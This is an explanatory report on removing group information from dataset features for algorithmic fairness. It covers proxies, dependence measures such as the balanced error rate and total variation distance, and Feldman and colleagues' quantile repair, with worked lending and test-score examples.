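# Altering the features of a dataset to remove group information, and what it costs in usefulness

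## Why deleting the protected attribute does not remove group information

Altering the features of a dataset to remove group information is a technique from algorithmic fairness, applied before a model is trained on the data. The records describe people, and the group is usually a race, a sex or an age band. The aim is a dataset that doesn't reveal who belongs to which group, even indirectly, but stays as useful as possible for prediction. The technique is needed because simply deleting the column that records the group doesn't achieve this.

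Suppose a lender has records of 600 past loans, half to members of one racial group and half to members of another. The lender deletes race and keeps one feature, whether the borrower's postcode is in the north or the south of the city. The counts below are invented.

| Group | Postcode | Borrowers | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged | North | 240 | 80 | 160 |
| Disadvantaged | South | 60 | 40 | 20 |
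| Advantaged | North | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Advantaged | South | 240 | 160 | 80 |

Within each postcode, both racial groups repaid at the same rate, which was one third in the north and two thirds in the south. A model trained on postcode alone will approve southerners and refuse northerners. Although race is not an input, the model approves 20% of the disadvantaged group and 80% of the advantaged one. Guessing race from postcode would give the correct answer for 480 of the 600 borrowers.

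Postcode is a proxy here, meaning a feature or combination of features that partly or wholly predicts the group. Pessach and Shmueli (2020) list proxies in their survey among the main causes of unfair predictions, because a model can act on group membership through inputs that look legitimate. Courts dealt with proxies before they became a concern in machine learning. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) starts from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the US Supreme Court stopped a company from hiring on intelligence test scores and high school diplomas. Both correlated strongly with race, although the company's rule did not mention race.

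### Notation and the independence argument

Six symbols cover most of what follows.

- S is the protected attribute, the group membership that the data should not reveal. With two groups, S = 1 marks the advantaged group and S = 0 the disadvantaged one.
- X stands for all the other features taken together, and X̃ for the same features after someone has altered them.
- Y is the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict (here, repayment), and Ŷ is the model's prediction.
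- λ is the repair level. At λ = 0 the features keep their original values, at λ = 1 the repair is complete, and values in between move the features part of the way.

The research papers do not agree on letters. Feldman and colleagues, for instance, write X for the protected attribute and Y for the features.

Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, give a short proof of when predictions carry no group information. Suppose a model receives X and nothing else. Once X is fixed, S can make no further difference to the prediction, so p(ŷ | x, s) = p(ŷ | x). Averaging over the members of group s gives

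p(ŷ | s) = ∫ p(ŷ | x) p(x | s) dx,

and averaging over the whole population gives

p(ŷ) = ∫ p(ŷ | x) p(x) dx.

The two right-hand sides differ only in the distribution of the features. If X is independent of S, then p(x | s) = p(x) for every group, so the integrals are equal and Ŷ is also independent of S.

Deleting S guarantees only the starting assumption that the model receives nothing but X. It does not change p(x | s). In the lender's data, the probability of a southern postcode is 0.2 in one group and 0.8 in the other. The model approves every applicant with a southern postcode and none with a northern one, so the groups' approval rates are also 0.2 and 0.8.

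If X is independent of S, any model's predictions from X will be too. A particular model can also make independent predictions when X depends on S. For example, a lender who approves everybody has equal approval rates even if postcodes differ between the groups. But if X depends on S, some set of feature values must be more common in one group than in the other, and a model that approves exactly the people in that set will have unequal approval rates. So a guarantee that covers every possible model requires X itself to be independent of S. This guarantee matters most when the person who prepares the data does not control what models others will train on it.

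Many people still believe that leaving out the protected attribute is enough. Johndrow and Lum quote a press release for a model intended for sentencing, whose developers left out race because "we do not want to punish people longer because of their race." They add that some vendors of predictive policing software advertise it as fair because it does not use race.

### How strongly the remaining features depend on race: Broward County

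Johndrow and Lum checked this on criminal records from Broward County, Florida. After they removed race, six features remained: age, sex, the number of adult prior offences, and three counts of juvenile charges (felonies, misdemeanours and others). The label was re-arrest within two years of release.

For each feature they grouped the values into categories where necessary, cross-tabulated the categories against race, and computed the G statistic,

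G = 2n Σ p̂(x, s) log [ p̂(x, s) / ( p̂(x) p̂(s) ) ],

where n is the number of people, p̂ denotes a proportion observed in the table, and the sum runs over all its cells. If the feature and race were independent, each cell's proportion would be close to the product of its row and column proportions, the logarithms would be near zero, and G would be small. G is also a scaled estimate of the mutual information between the two variables. Under independence it follows approximately a chi-squared distribution, which yields a p-value.

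| Feature | p-value for independence from race |
|---|---|
| Adult prior offences | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵⁸ |
| Age (logarithm) | 7.2 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 1.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Juvenile felonies | 8.0 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Sex | 8.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Other juvenile charges | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

All six tests reject independence, and correcting for multiple testing barely changes the p-values. The p-values show that the dependence exists but do not measure its size, since even a faint association produces a tiny p-value in a large enough sample. Each test also covers only one feature, so the results do not show what group information several features might carry together.

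The predictions are better evidence that the dependence matters in practice. Johndrow and Lum trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on the six features, without race. It predicted a probability of re-arrest above one half far more often for African American defendants than for others. With one half as the cut-off, the model wrongly flagged 24% of African Americans who were not re-arrested, compared with 13% of Caucasians and 12% of Hispanics who were not (these are the dataset's racial categories). Logistic regression, a much simpler model, produced about the same racial gap in predicted risk.

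### Three ways of changing the training data

If deleting the protected attribute is not enough, something else in the data has to change. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys 341 publications on reducing bias in classifiers, of which 123 change the training data. Most of the others change the learning algorithm or adjust a finished model.

One option is to change the labels, which Hort and colleagues call relabelling. The best-known version, "massaging", ranks records by how likely each is to deserve a positive label, then switches the labels of those near the decision boundary, typically in equal numbers in each direction. Choosing borderline cases limits the loss of accuracy.

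Another approach is to leave every value unchanged and adjust how much each record counts. Reweighing gives each record a weight based on its combination of group and label, so that a rare combination, such as a disadvantaged borrower with a positive label, counts more in training. Resampling has the same purpose, but it drops records, duplicates them or generates synthetic ones.

This report covers the remaining option, which is to keep the labels and alter the other features. Hort and colleagues call this perturbation, and much of the literature calls it repair. Their survey lists only eight papers under perturbation, but that undercounts the work. Its much larger "representation" category covers methods that learn a transformation of the data, and some of these also return altered versions of the original columns.

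Feldman and colleagues leave the labels untouched so that a model can still learn to predict them. Johndrow and Lum add a practical reason for altering the features instead. Several organisations can use the altered features to build whatever models they like, and the independence argument applies to every model. Relabelling does not give this protection when someone uses the same features to predict a different outcome.

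Altering the lender's postcode data can remove the information about race, but it makes predictions less accurate. Suppose the lender randomly picks 90 of the 240 disadvantaged northerners to record as southern, and 90 of the 240 advantaged southerners to record as northern. Each group now has 150 people in each postcode, so the altered postcode X̃ is independent of race. It still helps predict repayment, because most people kept their true postcode. If the people picked repaid at the usual rate for their real postcode, 170 of the 300 recorded southerners repaid, against 130 of the 300 recorded northerners. A model that approves only recorded southerners is correct for about 57% of borrowers, down from 67% on the original data. The lender also needed to know each borrower's race to make the change, which raises legal and practical questions.

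### What counts as equal treatment

Demographic parity holds when every group receives positive predictions at the same rate, that is, when P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1). For yes-or-no predictions, this is equivalent to Ŷ and S being independent, so a complete repair of the features guarantees it.

The disparate impact ratio compares the same two rates by division:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) / P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1).

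A ratio of 1 means parity, and the usual warning threshold is 0.8. Feldman and colleagues relate the ratio to how accurately a classifier can guess S from X. They measure this accuracy by the balanced error rate, which is the unweighted average of the classifier's error rates on the two groups.

Equalised odds conditions on the label by requiring every group to have the same true positive rate (the share of actual repayers whom the model approves) and the same false positive rate (the share of actual defaulters whom it approves).

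The table applies these measures to three ways of deciding the lender's 600 cases. Paired figures give the disadvantaged group first.

| Decision rule | Accuracy | Approval rates | True positive rates | False positive rates | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the south | 67% | 20%, 80% | 33%, 89% | 11%, 67% | 0.25 |
| Approve the south, altered postcodes | 57% | 50%, 50% | 58%, 56% | 44%, 42% | 1.00 |
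| Approve exactly those who repay | 100% | 40%, 60% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0.67 |

The first row follows from the counts. In the disadvantaged group, 120 people repaid and 40 of them live in the south, so the true positive rate is 40/120, or 33%. Of the 180 who defaulted, 20 live in the south, so the false positive rate is 11%. The ratio of approval rates is 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. In the second row, the two groups' error rates are also close, but this is due to the particular numbers in this example. Features that are independent of the group guarantee equal approval rates but not equal error rates.

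The third row illustrates an objection that Pessach and Shmueli raise against both demographic parity and the disparate impact ratio. A perfect predictor fails them whenever the groups' base rates (the shares with a positive label) differ, as they do here at 40% and 60%. Equalised odds avoids this problem but treats the labels as accurate. Johndrow and Lum think that makes it unsuitable for re-arrest data. They cite evidence that police arrest African American drug users at several times the rate of Caucasian users, although the two populations use drugs at roughly the same rate. If the label's errors differ by race, equal error rates against that label are a poor standard. The choice of measure seems to depend largely on how far one trusts Y, which none of these formulas can determine.

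Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the 0.8 threshold to regulatory guidance from California in 1972. By one participant's account, the figure was a compromise between those who wanted 70% and those who wanted 90%. Federal employment guidelines codified it in 1978. Under Equal Employment Opportunity Commission regulations (EEOC, 2024), agencies generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Smaller gaps can still count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if they are based on small numbers. Watkins and Chen object that computer scientists have turned this screening device into a definition of disparate impact. Courts give more weight to significance tests, and an employer can defend a disparity as a business necessity.

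The guidelines may not stay in force. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* describes a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 that found them inconsistent with federal employment discrimination law. According to the National Law Review, the federal regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 on rescinding the Commission's part of the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission went to the White House for review. Researchers use 0.8 as a benchmark, and that use does not depend on the guidelines remaining in force.

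### The datasets that recur

Experiments on repair return again and again to four public datasets.

- Adult income has 48,842 records with 14 attributes each. The label is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute is usually sex, sometimes race.
- German credit has 1,000 records with 20 attributes and a label of good or bad credit. The protected attribute is age, commonly split at 25 because earlier researchers found the most discrimination at that point.
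- Ricci holds the results of 118 firefighters who sat promotion exams, from the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. It records the exam taken, the oral, written and combined scores, and race. Feldman and colleagues count everyone with a combined score of at least 70% as promoted, although in reality there were fewer posts than eligible candidates.
- Broward County, often called COMPAS, comes from the news organisation ProPublica, which joined criminal histories to the scores of a commercial risk assessment tool of that name. ProPublica found that the tool had wrongly marked as future reoffenders 45% of the African Americans who were not re-arrested, against 24% of the Caucasians. The tool's maker replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups.

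## Measuring how well the features predict group membership

Repair relies on a test of whether the features predict S. If nobody can predict S from them better than chance, no model that uses them can treat the groups very differently. Feldman and colleagues illustrate the test with Alice, who makes decisions with a secret algorithm, and Bob, who has to check whether it could have a disparate impact. Bob takes the data Alice uses, without S, and tries to predict S from it. If he can't, he clears her. Like the independence argument in the previous section, his verdict doesn't depend on a particular algorithm or outcome, but he has to trust that Alice isn't secretly using S itself.

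### The balanced error rate

Bob needs a way to score his guesses, and ordinary accuracy is a poor one when one group is small. If 90% of the records belong to the advantaged group, a classifier that always answers "advantaged" is right 90% of the time and has learned nothing. The balanced error rate (BER) avoids this by giving both groups equal weight. For a classifier f that guesses S from X,

BER(f) = ½ [ P(f(X) = 0 | S = 1) + P(f(X) = 1 | S = 0) ].

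Always guessing the advantaged group is never wrong for that group and always wrong for the other, so its balanced error rate, the average of the two groups' error rates, is 0.5, the same as a coin toss. In the lender's data from the previous section, guessing race from postcode is wrong for a fifth of each group, so its balanced error rate is 0.2.

Some research papers still compare a classifier's accuracy with that of always guessing the larger group. *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* (2022) reports this comparison alongside the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the AUC doesn't depend on group sizes. The paper found very small gains in hiding group membership when measured by AUC, and it recommends that later work use AUC.

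### From the four-fifths ratio to a threshold

Feldman and colleagues connect the balanced error rate to the disparate impact ratio by turning a biased model into a guesser of S. Suppose a model approves a share β of the disadvantaged group and a share α of the advantaged group, and the ratio β/α is 0.8 or less. Then α is at least 1.25β. Now guess that everyone the model approves is advantaged and everyone it refuses is disadvantaged. These guesses are wrong for the advantaged people it refuses (a share 1 − α) and for the disadvantaged people it approves (a share β), so

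BER = ½ (1 − α + β) ≤ ½ (1 − 1.25β + β) = ½ − β/8.

With β = 0.3, a ratio of 0.8 or less requires α to be at least 0.375, so the balanced error rate is at most ½ (0.625 + 0.3) = 0.4625. If Bob knows that every possible guesser has a balanced error rate above 0.4625, he therefore knows that no model that approves 30% of the disadvantaged group can have a ratio of 0.8 or less. The converse also holds. Let β now be the share of the disadvantaged group that a guesser labels advantaged. If the guesser's balanced error rate is at or below the threshold for that β, using its guesses as decisions produces a ratio of at most 0.8.

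Because β depends on the model, a certificate for one value of β may not cover a model with a lower value. Feldman and colleagues estimate β from the data and suggest using the low end of the range when it is uncertain. If the best possible guesser has a balanced error rate of 0.47, the data pass for β = 0.3. But a stricter model could approve 10% of the disadvantaged group and 16% of the advantaged group. Used to guess group membership, that model has a balanced error rate of 0.47, and its disparate impact ratio is 0.625.

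As β approaches 0, the test becomes uninformative because only data that are almost perfectly independent of S can pass. For example, approval rates of 1% and 1.25% give a ratio of 0.8, although a gap of a quarter of a percentage point is almost no help in guessing S. The threshold is then 0.49875, and no dataset can have a lowest balanced error rate above 0.5. Feldman and colleagues worry that a company could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group without hiring them, which lowers β. That worry seems overstated, because if the company hires other applicants at the same rate as before, a lower β also lowers the ratio.

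### Total variation distance

del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, express the best possible guess in terms of the data alone. Any guesser amounts to a set A of feature values that it labels advantaged. Its balanced error rate is

½ ( 1 − [ P(X ∈ A | S = 1) − P(X ∈ A | S = 0) ] ).

The best guesser chooses the set that makes the difference in square brackets as large as possible. That largest difference is the total variation distance between the two groups' feature distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Writing d for this distance,

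lowest BER = ½ (1 − d).

For the lender, the best set is the southern postcodes, so d = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the lowest balanced error rate is 0.2.

The same quantity limits the disparate impact ratio. A model's approval rates for the two groups can differ by at most d, so α is at most β + d, and

β/α ≥ β / (β + d).

The lender's model reaches this limit exactly, at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. To guarantee a ratio above 0.8, d must be below β/4, which is equivalent to Feldman and colleagues' threshold. The last column below shows what a distance of 0.06 guarantees.

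| Approval rate β | Lowest BER must exceed | d must be below | Guaranteed ratio if d = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.4375 | 0.125 | 0.89 |
| 0.30 | 0.4625 | 0.075 | 0.83 |
| 0.10 | 0.4875 | 0.025 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.49875 | 0.0025 | 0.14 |

Even when the balanced error rate is close to chance, a model can therefore approve the two groups at very different rates. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a feature is normally distributed in each group, with a standard deviation of √5 and a mean of 5 for the advantaged group and 4 for the disadvantaged group. The total variation distance is about 0.18, so even the best possible predictor of group membership has a balanced error rate of 0.41. A model that approves everyone above 5 accepts 50% of the advantaged group and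 33% of the disadvantaged group, a ratio of 0.65.

del Barrio and colleagues consider total variation the natural distance for fairness but hard to compute, which is why many repair methods work with the Wasserstein distance. The two can disagree badly. If every salary in one group were an even number of pence and every salary in the other an odd number, the distributions could be a penny apart in Wasserstein distance while their total variation distance was 1.

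### Certification with a trained classifier

In practice nobody knows the two distributions, so an auditor trains a classifier to predict S and measures its balanced error rate. Finding the classifier with the lowest balanced error is computationally intractable in general, so Feldman and colleagues use a standard substitute, a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary as far as possible from both. They give more weight to errors on the smaller group. If the classifier's balanced error rate is above ½ − β/8, they certify the data.

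They tested this on the Ricci, German credit and Adult datasets. They made 21 versions of each dataset: the original, plus ten levels of each of two variants of their repair. On each version, they trained simple classifiers (logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and Gaussian naive Bayes) to predict S and, separately, the label. They then compared the balanced error rate for predicting S with the disparate impact ratio of the label predictions.

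Versions above the threshold almost never had a ratio below 0.8. The exceptions were a few points very close to the line, which Feldman and colleagues attribute to error in estimating β. Many versions below the threshold also had acceptable ratios with some classifiers. This is consistent with the theory, because failing certification means only that some model could have a disparate impact. For each of these versions, at least one of the three classifiers had a ratio near or below 0.8.

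The experiment is a mild test, because it used the same three simple methods both to predict S and to make decisions. The theorem requires the lowest balanced error rate that any classifier could achieve in predicting S, but testing one classifier gives only that classifier's rate. A classifier that predicts S well proves that the data reveal S, but if it fails, a better one might still succeed. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warned that users whose models are more powerful than those used to obscure the data may be able to recover the protected attribute.

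### Recovering S with stronger predictors

Most of the evidence on this comes from learned representations, in which a neural network replaces the original columns with new numerical ones. This evidence applies only indirectly to repaired columns, though the auditing problem is the same.

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, ran about 110,000 automated model searches to recover S from the output of eight methods on six datasets. Methods that add randomness or round their output to a few values brought the searches close to chance at high settings, but the deterministic methods mostly did not. One deterministic method gave fairly equal decisions on the COMPAS data even though its output still revealed S. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that when S and Y are correlated, a model can look fair because it predicts Y badly.

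A linear classifier is especially likely to miss group information that remains in the features. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to keep group information out of the features used for prediction, then tried to recover S from those features with a linear classifier and with a small neural network. The figures are balanced accuracies, meaning the share of correct guesses in each group, averaged across groups.

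| Dataset | Chance | Linear classifier | Neural network | Neural network, without removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (two groups) | 50% | 60.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| UTKFace photographs (three groups) | 33% | 48.9% | 60.6% | 68.2% |
| COMPAS (four groups) | 25% | 25.3% | 35.2% | 48.5% |

On COMPAS, an auditor using only a linear classifier would have concluded that the features contained no group information. On Adult, the removal barely affected how well the neural network predicted group membership. The gap between linear classifiers and neural networks was wider still on features from CLIP, a large image model, where linear classifiers recovered gender with 50–64% balanced accuracy and neural networks with 89–97%. Shkabrii and colleagues say that their method reduces linear dependence and does not remove S entirely.

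*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar failure of adversarial training, in which one network learns features that keep a second network from predicting an attribute. The second network's predictions got worse during training, but a new classifier trained afterwards could still recover attributes. Some recent work nevertheless relies on linear tests. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.542 for predicting S with a linear classifier, which does not show how well a nonlinear classifier would predict it.

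Trying several kinds of classifier is a better audit than trying one. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested its method with neural networks, a nonlinear support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier. On representations of short biographies, the three additional classifiers predicted gender only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points more accurately than always choosing the larger group. They still predicted profession correctly about 74% of the time. This is good evidence that the method removed gender information, but it doesn't guarantee that no other classifier could recover it.

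A guarantee needs a bound on the total variation distance, d. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) used a method that estimates each group's feature distribution and transforms it reversibly, so that d can be computed afterwards. No guesser's balanced accuracy can exceed (1 + d)/2. On Adult this ceiling was 0.55, so d was about 0.1, which guarantees that a model meets the four-fifths rule only if it approves more than about 40% of the disadvantaged group. The ceiling also depends on how accurate the estimated distributions are.

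Parikh and colleagues found that the labels can also help predict S. In the same experiment, they had removed half the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate. The best of their five auditors reached an AUC of 0.58 on the transformed Adult data, but the AUC was 0.85 among people with the same label. When base rates differ, making the groups' overall distributions more similar can make their distributions within each label less similar. Someone who has both the labels and the features may therefore predict S far better than the usual audit suggests.

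### Correlation, mutual information and kernel measures

Auditors also use measures of dependence that don't involve training a classifier, such as mutual information. It is zero exactly when X and S are independent, and the G statistic in the previous section estimates it up to a factor of 2n. The next table compares it with other measures on three invented features, assuming two groups of equal size. The first is the lender's postcode. The second is weekly working hours in a workforce where everyone in one group works 40 hours and the other group is split evenly between 20 and 60. The third is a rare employer code shared by 1% of the disadvantaged group and nobody else.

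| Feature | Correlation (size) | Mutual information (bits) | Lowest BER | Highest share of one group at any value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Working hours | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| Employer code | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 100% |

Correlation detects only straight-line relationships. If both groups average 40 hours, for example, the correlation between hours and group is zero, even if each person's hours reveal their group. Mutual information detects dependence of any shape, but it is hard to estimate when there are many features and is a poor guide to how easily a real classifier could exploit the dependence. Cerrato and colleagues prove that mapping distinct inputs to distinct outputs leaves mutual information with group membership unchanged. Such a transformation may still move members of different groups so close together that classifiers struggle to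 separate them. This helps explain how data can pass an audit and later reveal group membership to a better classifier.

Kernel measures compare records in pairs. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, is high when records with similar features also tend to belong to the same group. From n records, Shkabrii and colleagues estimate it as

HSIC = tr(K H L H) / (n − 1)²,

where K holds the similarity of every pair of records' features, L holds the similarity of their groups, H subtracts averages, and tr sums the diagonal. The choice of similarity function, or kernel, decides what it can detect. With a linear kernel, HSIC compares only the groups' means and would miss the working-hours pattern. With a Gaussian kernel, its true value is zero only under independence, and it can handle many features at once. But its size depends on the kernel, so no fixed value counts as safe. Shkabrii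 and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel in training, and their neural network still recovered S on Adult.

Mutual information and the balanced error rate average over everyone, so the employer code barely affects them. Whether that matters depends on the legal concern. A model that refuses everyone with the code and approves everyone else has a disparate impact ratio of 0.99, but it refuses 1% of the disadvantaged group because of a value that only members of that group have. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) treats this as a risk of disparate treatment, meaning decisions based on group membership or a stand-in for it. Sharma's test finds the region of a feature's values where group membership is most concentrated and flags the feature if that concentration reaches a threshold.

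A single threshold for all groups would be much harder to reach for small ones. A region in which 95% of people belong to the group requires values 19 times as common among members as among others if the group is half the population, but about 614 times if it is 3%. Sharma instead fixes this multiple, B, and sets the threshold for a group that makes up a share q of the population at

T = Bq / (1 − q + Bq).

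With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for the larger group and 37% for the smaller. The auditor must also choose a minimum region size. Small regions reveal small pockets but produce more false alarms, and in a region of one record the share is always 0% or 100%. The test examines one feature at a time, so it can pass two features that reveal S only in combination.

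## Matching quantiles one feature at a time

The best-known way to change features so that they reveal less about S is the repair that Feldman and colleagues proposed alongside their certification test. It handles one numerical feature at a time. For each person, it finds their rank within their own group, then replaces their value with the value at that rank in a target distribution that all groups share. If a borrower earns more than 70% of their own group, their repaired income is the 70th percentile of the target. The repair does not change S or the labels.

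### The full repair

Let F_s(x) be the share of group s with a value of x or less. Its inverse, F_s⁻¹(u), is the group's value at rank u, so F_s⁻¹(0.5) is the group's median. If A is the target distribution, the repaired value is

X̃ = F_A⁻¹(F_s(X)).

This makes the feature independent of S as long as the feature is continuous, so that people don't tie. In every group, 10% of people rank in the bottom tenth of their own group, 10% in the next tenth, and so on. The ranks F_s(X) are therefore spread evenly in every group, and using a single target to convert them to values gives each group the same distribution of repaired values.

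Many targets would achieve this, including one group's own distribution. Feldman and colleagues choose the one that moves the data least. At each rank u, they collect the groups' values at that rank and take the median:

F_A⁻¹(u) = median over s of F_s⁻¹(u).

On a number line, the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another is to match them rank by rank. The Wasserstein distance between group s and the target is therefore the average gap between their values at the same rank,

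W(s, A) = ∫₀¹ | F_s⁻¹(u) − F_A⁻¹(u) | du.

The total movement is the sum of these distances over the groups. Each rank contributes to the total separately, so we can minimize it by choosing, at each rank, the number with the smallest total distance from the groups' values, which is their median. The medians never decrease as the rank rises, so together they form a valid distribution.

With two groups, every number between the two values gives the same total, and the convention is to take the midpoint. The total counts each group once, whatever its size, so the median target may not minimise the average movement per person. Suppose the groups' values at some rank are 250 points apart and one group makes up 90% of the population. The midpoint moves everyone at that rank by 125 points, while moving only the smaller group to the larger group's value would move people by 25 points on average.

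### Invented test scores

Feldman and colleagues illustrate the repair with invented scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test. Women's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's with a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. A woman z standard deviations above her group's mean scores 550 + 100z, and a man in the same position scores 400 + 50z. The midpoint of the two scores is 475 + 75z, so the target distribution has a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75.

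| Person | Original score | Standard deviations above group mean | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 750 | 2 | 625 |
| Man | 500 | 2 | 625 |
| Woman | 550 | 0 | 475 |
| Man | 450 | 1 | 550 |

The woman with 750 and the man with 500 both end up with 625. Feldman and colleagues place them at the 95th percentile, but each score is two standard deviations above its group's mean, which is the 97.7th percentile. The repaired scores are correct either way.

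A college that admitted everyone with an original score above 625 would take 23% of the women and almost none of the men. With the same cut-off on repaired scores, it would take 2.3% of each group.

The repair keeps the order of people within each group, which Feldman and colleagues call strong rank preservation, but it can change the order between groups. In the table, the woman with 550 originally outscored the man with 450, and after the repair she is 75 points behind him. This may correct an error if the test understated men's ability, but if the test measured ability accurately, the repair has put a weaker candidate ahead of a stronger one. In either case, the algorithm treats people with equal ranks within their groups as equivalent, and we can't tell from the feature alone whether they are.

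Feldman and colleagues point to an admissions policy that also ranks people within groups. Texas law gives the top 10% of every high school class a place at the University of Texas. Students are grouped by school, which correlates with race. The repair can likewise define groups by a stand-in for the protected attribute, or by a combination of several attributes.

For a continuous feature, anyone who knows a person's group can reverse the repair and recover the original value. A model that receives only X̃ can't do this, so although it can still compare members of the same group as before, it can't determine whether a difference between two people from different groups existed in the original data.

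### Partial repair by rank and by value

Full repair may reduce accuracy too much, so Feldman and colleagues offer two ways of moving each value only a fraction λ of the way to its fully repaired value.

Their "geometric" repair works on the values themselves:

X̃ = (1 − λ) X + λ F_A⁻¹(F_s(X)).

At λ = 0.5, the score of the woman with 750 moves halfway to 625, becoming 687.5, and the score of the man with 500 becomes 562.5. The gap between the groups' mean scores falls from 150 to 75. In general, partial repair moves each group's distribution exactly λ times as far, in Wasserstein distance, as full repair would, and it preserves the order within each group.

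Their "combinatorial" repair moves people along a list of existing values, so it doesn't create values that never occur in the data. In its formal definition, the list contains each group's value at the person's rank, and the person moves part of the way towards the middle of the list. With two groups, the list has only two entries, which leaves little room for a partial move. In their experiments, Feldman and colleagues instead use all the valid values of the feature. Suppose these are 500, 510, 520, 590, 625, 640, 650, 660 and 750. The woman with 750 is four places above her fully repaired score of 625, so at λ = 0.5 she moves down two places to 650. The man with 500 is four places below 625, so he moves up two places to 520.

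| Person | Original | By value, λ = 0.5 | By rank, λ = 0.5 | Full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 750 | 687.5 | 650 | 625 |
| Man | 500 | 562.5 | 520 | 625 |

Feldman and colleagues warn that the combinatorial repair, as they define it, can reverse the order of two people in the same group. This can happen because each rank has its own list. Using a single list for everyone avoids reversals, although two people may end up tied.

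They conjecture that the combinatorial repair hides S better as λ increases. The section on optimal transport discusses how well a partial repair of either kind hides S.

### What the repair cost in accuracy

Feldman and colleagues measured utility as balanced accuracy in predicting the label, where 50% is chance. They used the 21 versions of each dataset described in the previous section, with λ rising in steps of 0.1. On Adult and German credit, they trained a linear support vector machine that gave both labels equal weight. On Ricci, they applied the original pass mark of 70% to the repaired scores and treated the original pass decisions as correct.

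All three datasets began with a disparate impact ratio below 0.8, and enough repair brought each one above it. The cost differed greatly.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Balanced accuracy, unrepaired | Balanced accuracy, full repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | about 74% | about 72% |
| German credit | Age (split at 25) | about 72% | about 50% |

The geometric and combinatorial repairs gave similar results at every level. Some partial repairs pushed the ratio above 1, and Feldman and colleagues count these as unfair to the majority.

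Before any repair, Feldman and colleagues removed every unordered categorical feature, because such features have no ranks. On Adult, these include occupation, marital status and country of origin. The 74% is therefore the accuracy of a model that already lacks them, and the two-point loss doesn't include any accuracy lost by removing them.

The drop to chance accuracy on German credit is harder to explain. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the decisions recorded in the data caused it, and note that other fairness methods also lost accuracy there. But the repair keeps each person's rank within their age group, so features that predict credit risk within a group ought to remain useful. The dataset is also small, with about 330 records in the test set, and several of its numerical features take only a few values. The repair works poorly under both conditions, as explained below. The experiment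 doesn't separate these explanations, so the drop is weak evidence about how much accuracy must be lost to achieve independence from age.

Repairing for several protected attributes at once caused little loss of usefulness, at least on the Adult dataset. Feldman and colleagues repaired the data for sex alone, for race alone (white or non-white), and for the four combinations of the two. The loss from the joint repair was close to the larger of the two separate losses, not their sum, and balanced accuracy stayed between roughly 71% and 74% throughout. They attribute this to the size of the dataset, which leaves plenty of people in each combination. Their disparate impact ratio for the joint repair is an average over white women, non-white men and non-white women, each compared with white men, so it can look acceptable even when one of the three groups is well below 0.8.

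They also compared the repair with three earlier fairness methods on Adult and German credit. For any level of fairness, some combination of repaired dataset and classifier was more accurate than the competing methods. However, even on unrepaired data, their logistic regression was fairer and more accurate than the logistic regression baseline in the earlier work, so some of the advantage came from how they trained the classifier. They suggest that weighting the two labels equally may explain the difference between the baselines.

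### Yes/no features and unordered categories

The repair needs a feature whose values can be ranked with few ties. The values of a yes/no feature can be ranked, but almost everyone ties, and applying the formula directly to such a feature can make the group easier to guess.

The lender's postcode shows how. Code north as 0 and south as 1. In the disadvantaged group, 80% of people have a 0, and in the advantaged group 20% do. At the lowest fifth of ranks both groups have the value 0, and at the highest fifth both have 1. In between, one group has 0 and the other 1, so the target is 0.5. Everyone with the same postcode in the same group has the same F_s(X), which gives these repaired values:

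| Group | Postcode | Share of group | F_s(X) | Repaired value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged | North | 80% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Disadvantaged | South | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Advantaged | North | 20% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Advantaged | South | 80% | 1 | 1 |

A value of 0.5 now identifies a disadvantaged borrower with certainty, and a value of 0 identifies an advantaged one. The lowest possible balanced error rate for guessing race has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, so the repaired postcode reveals more about race than the original did.

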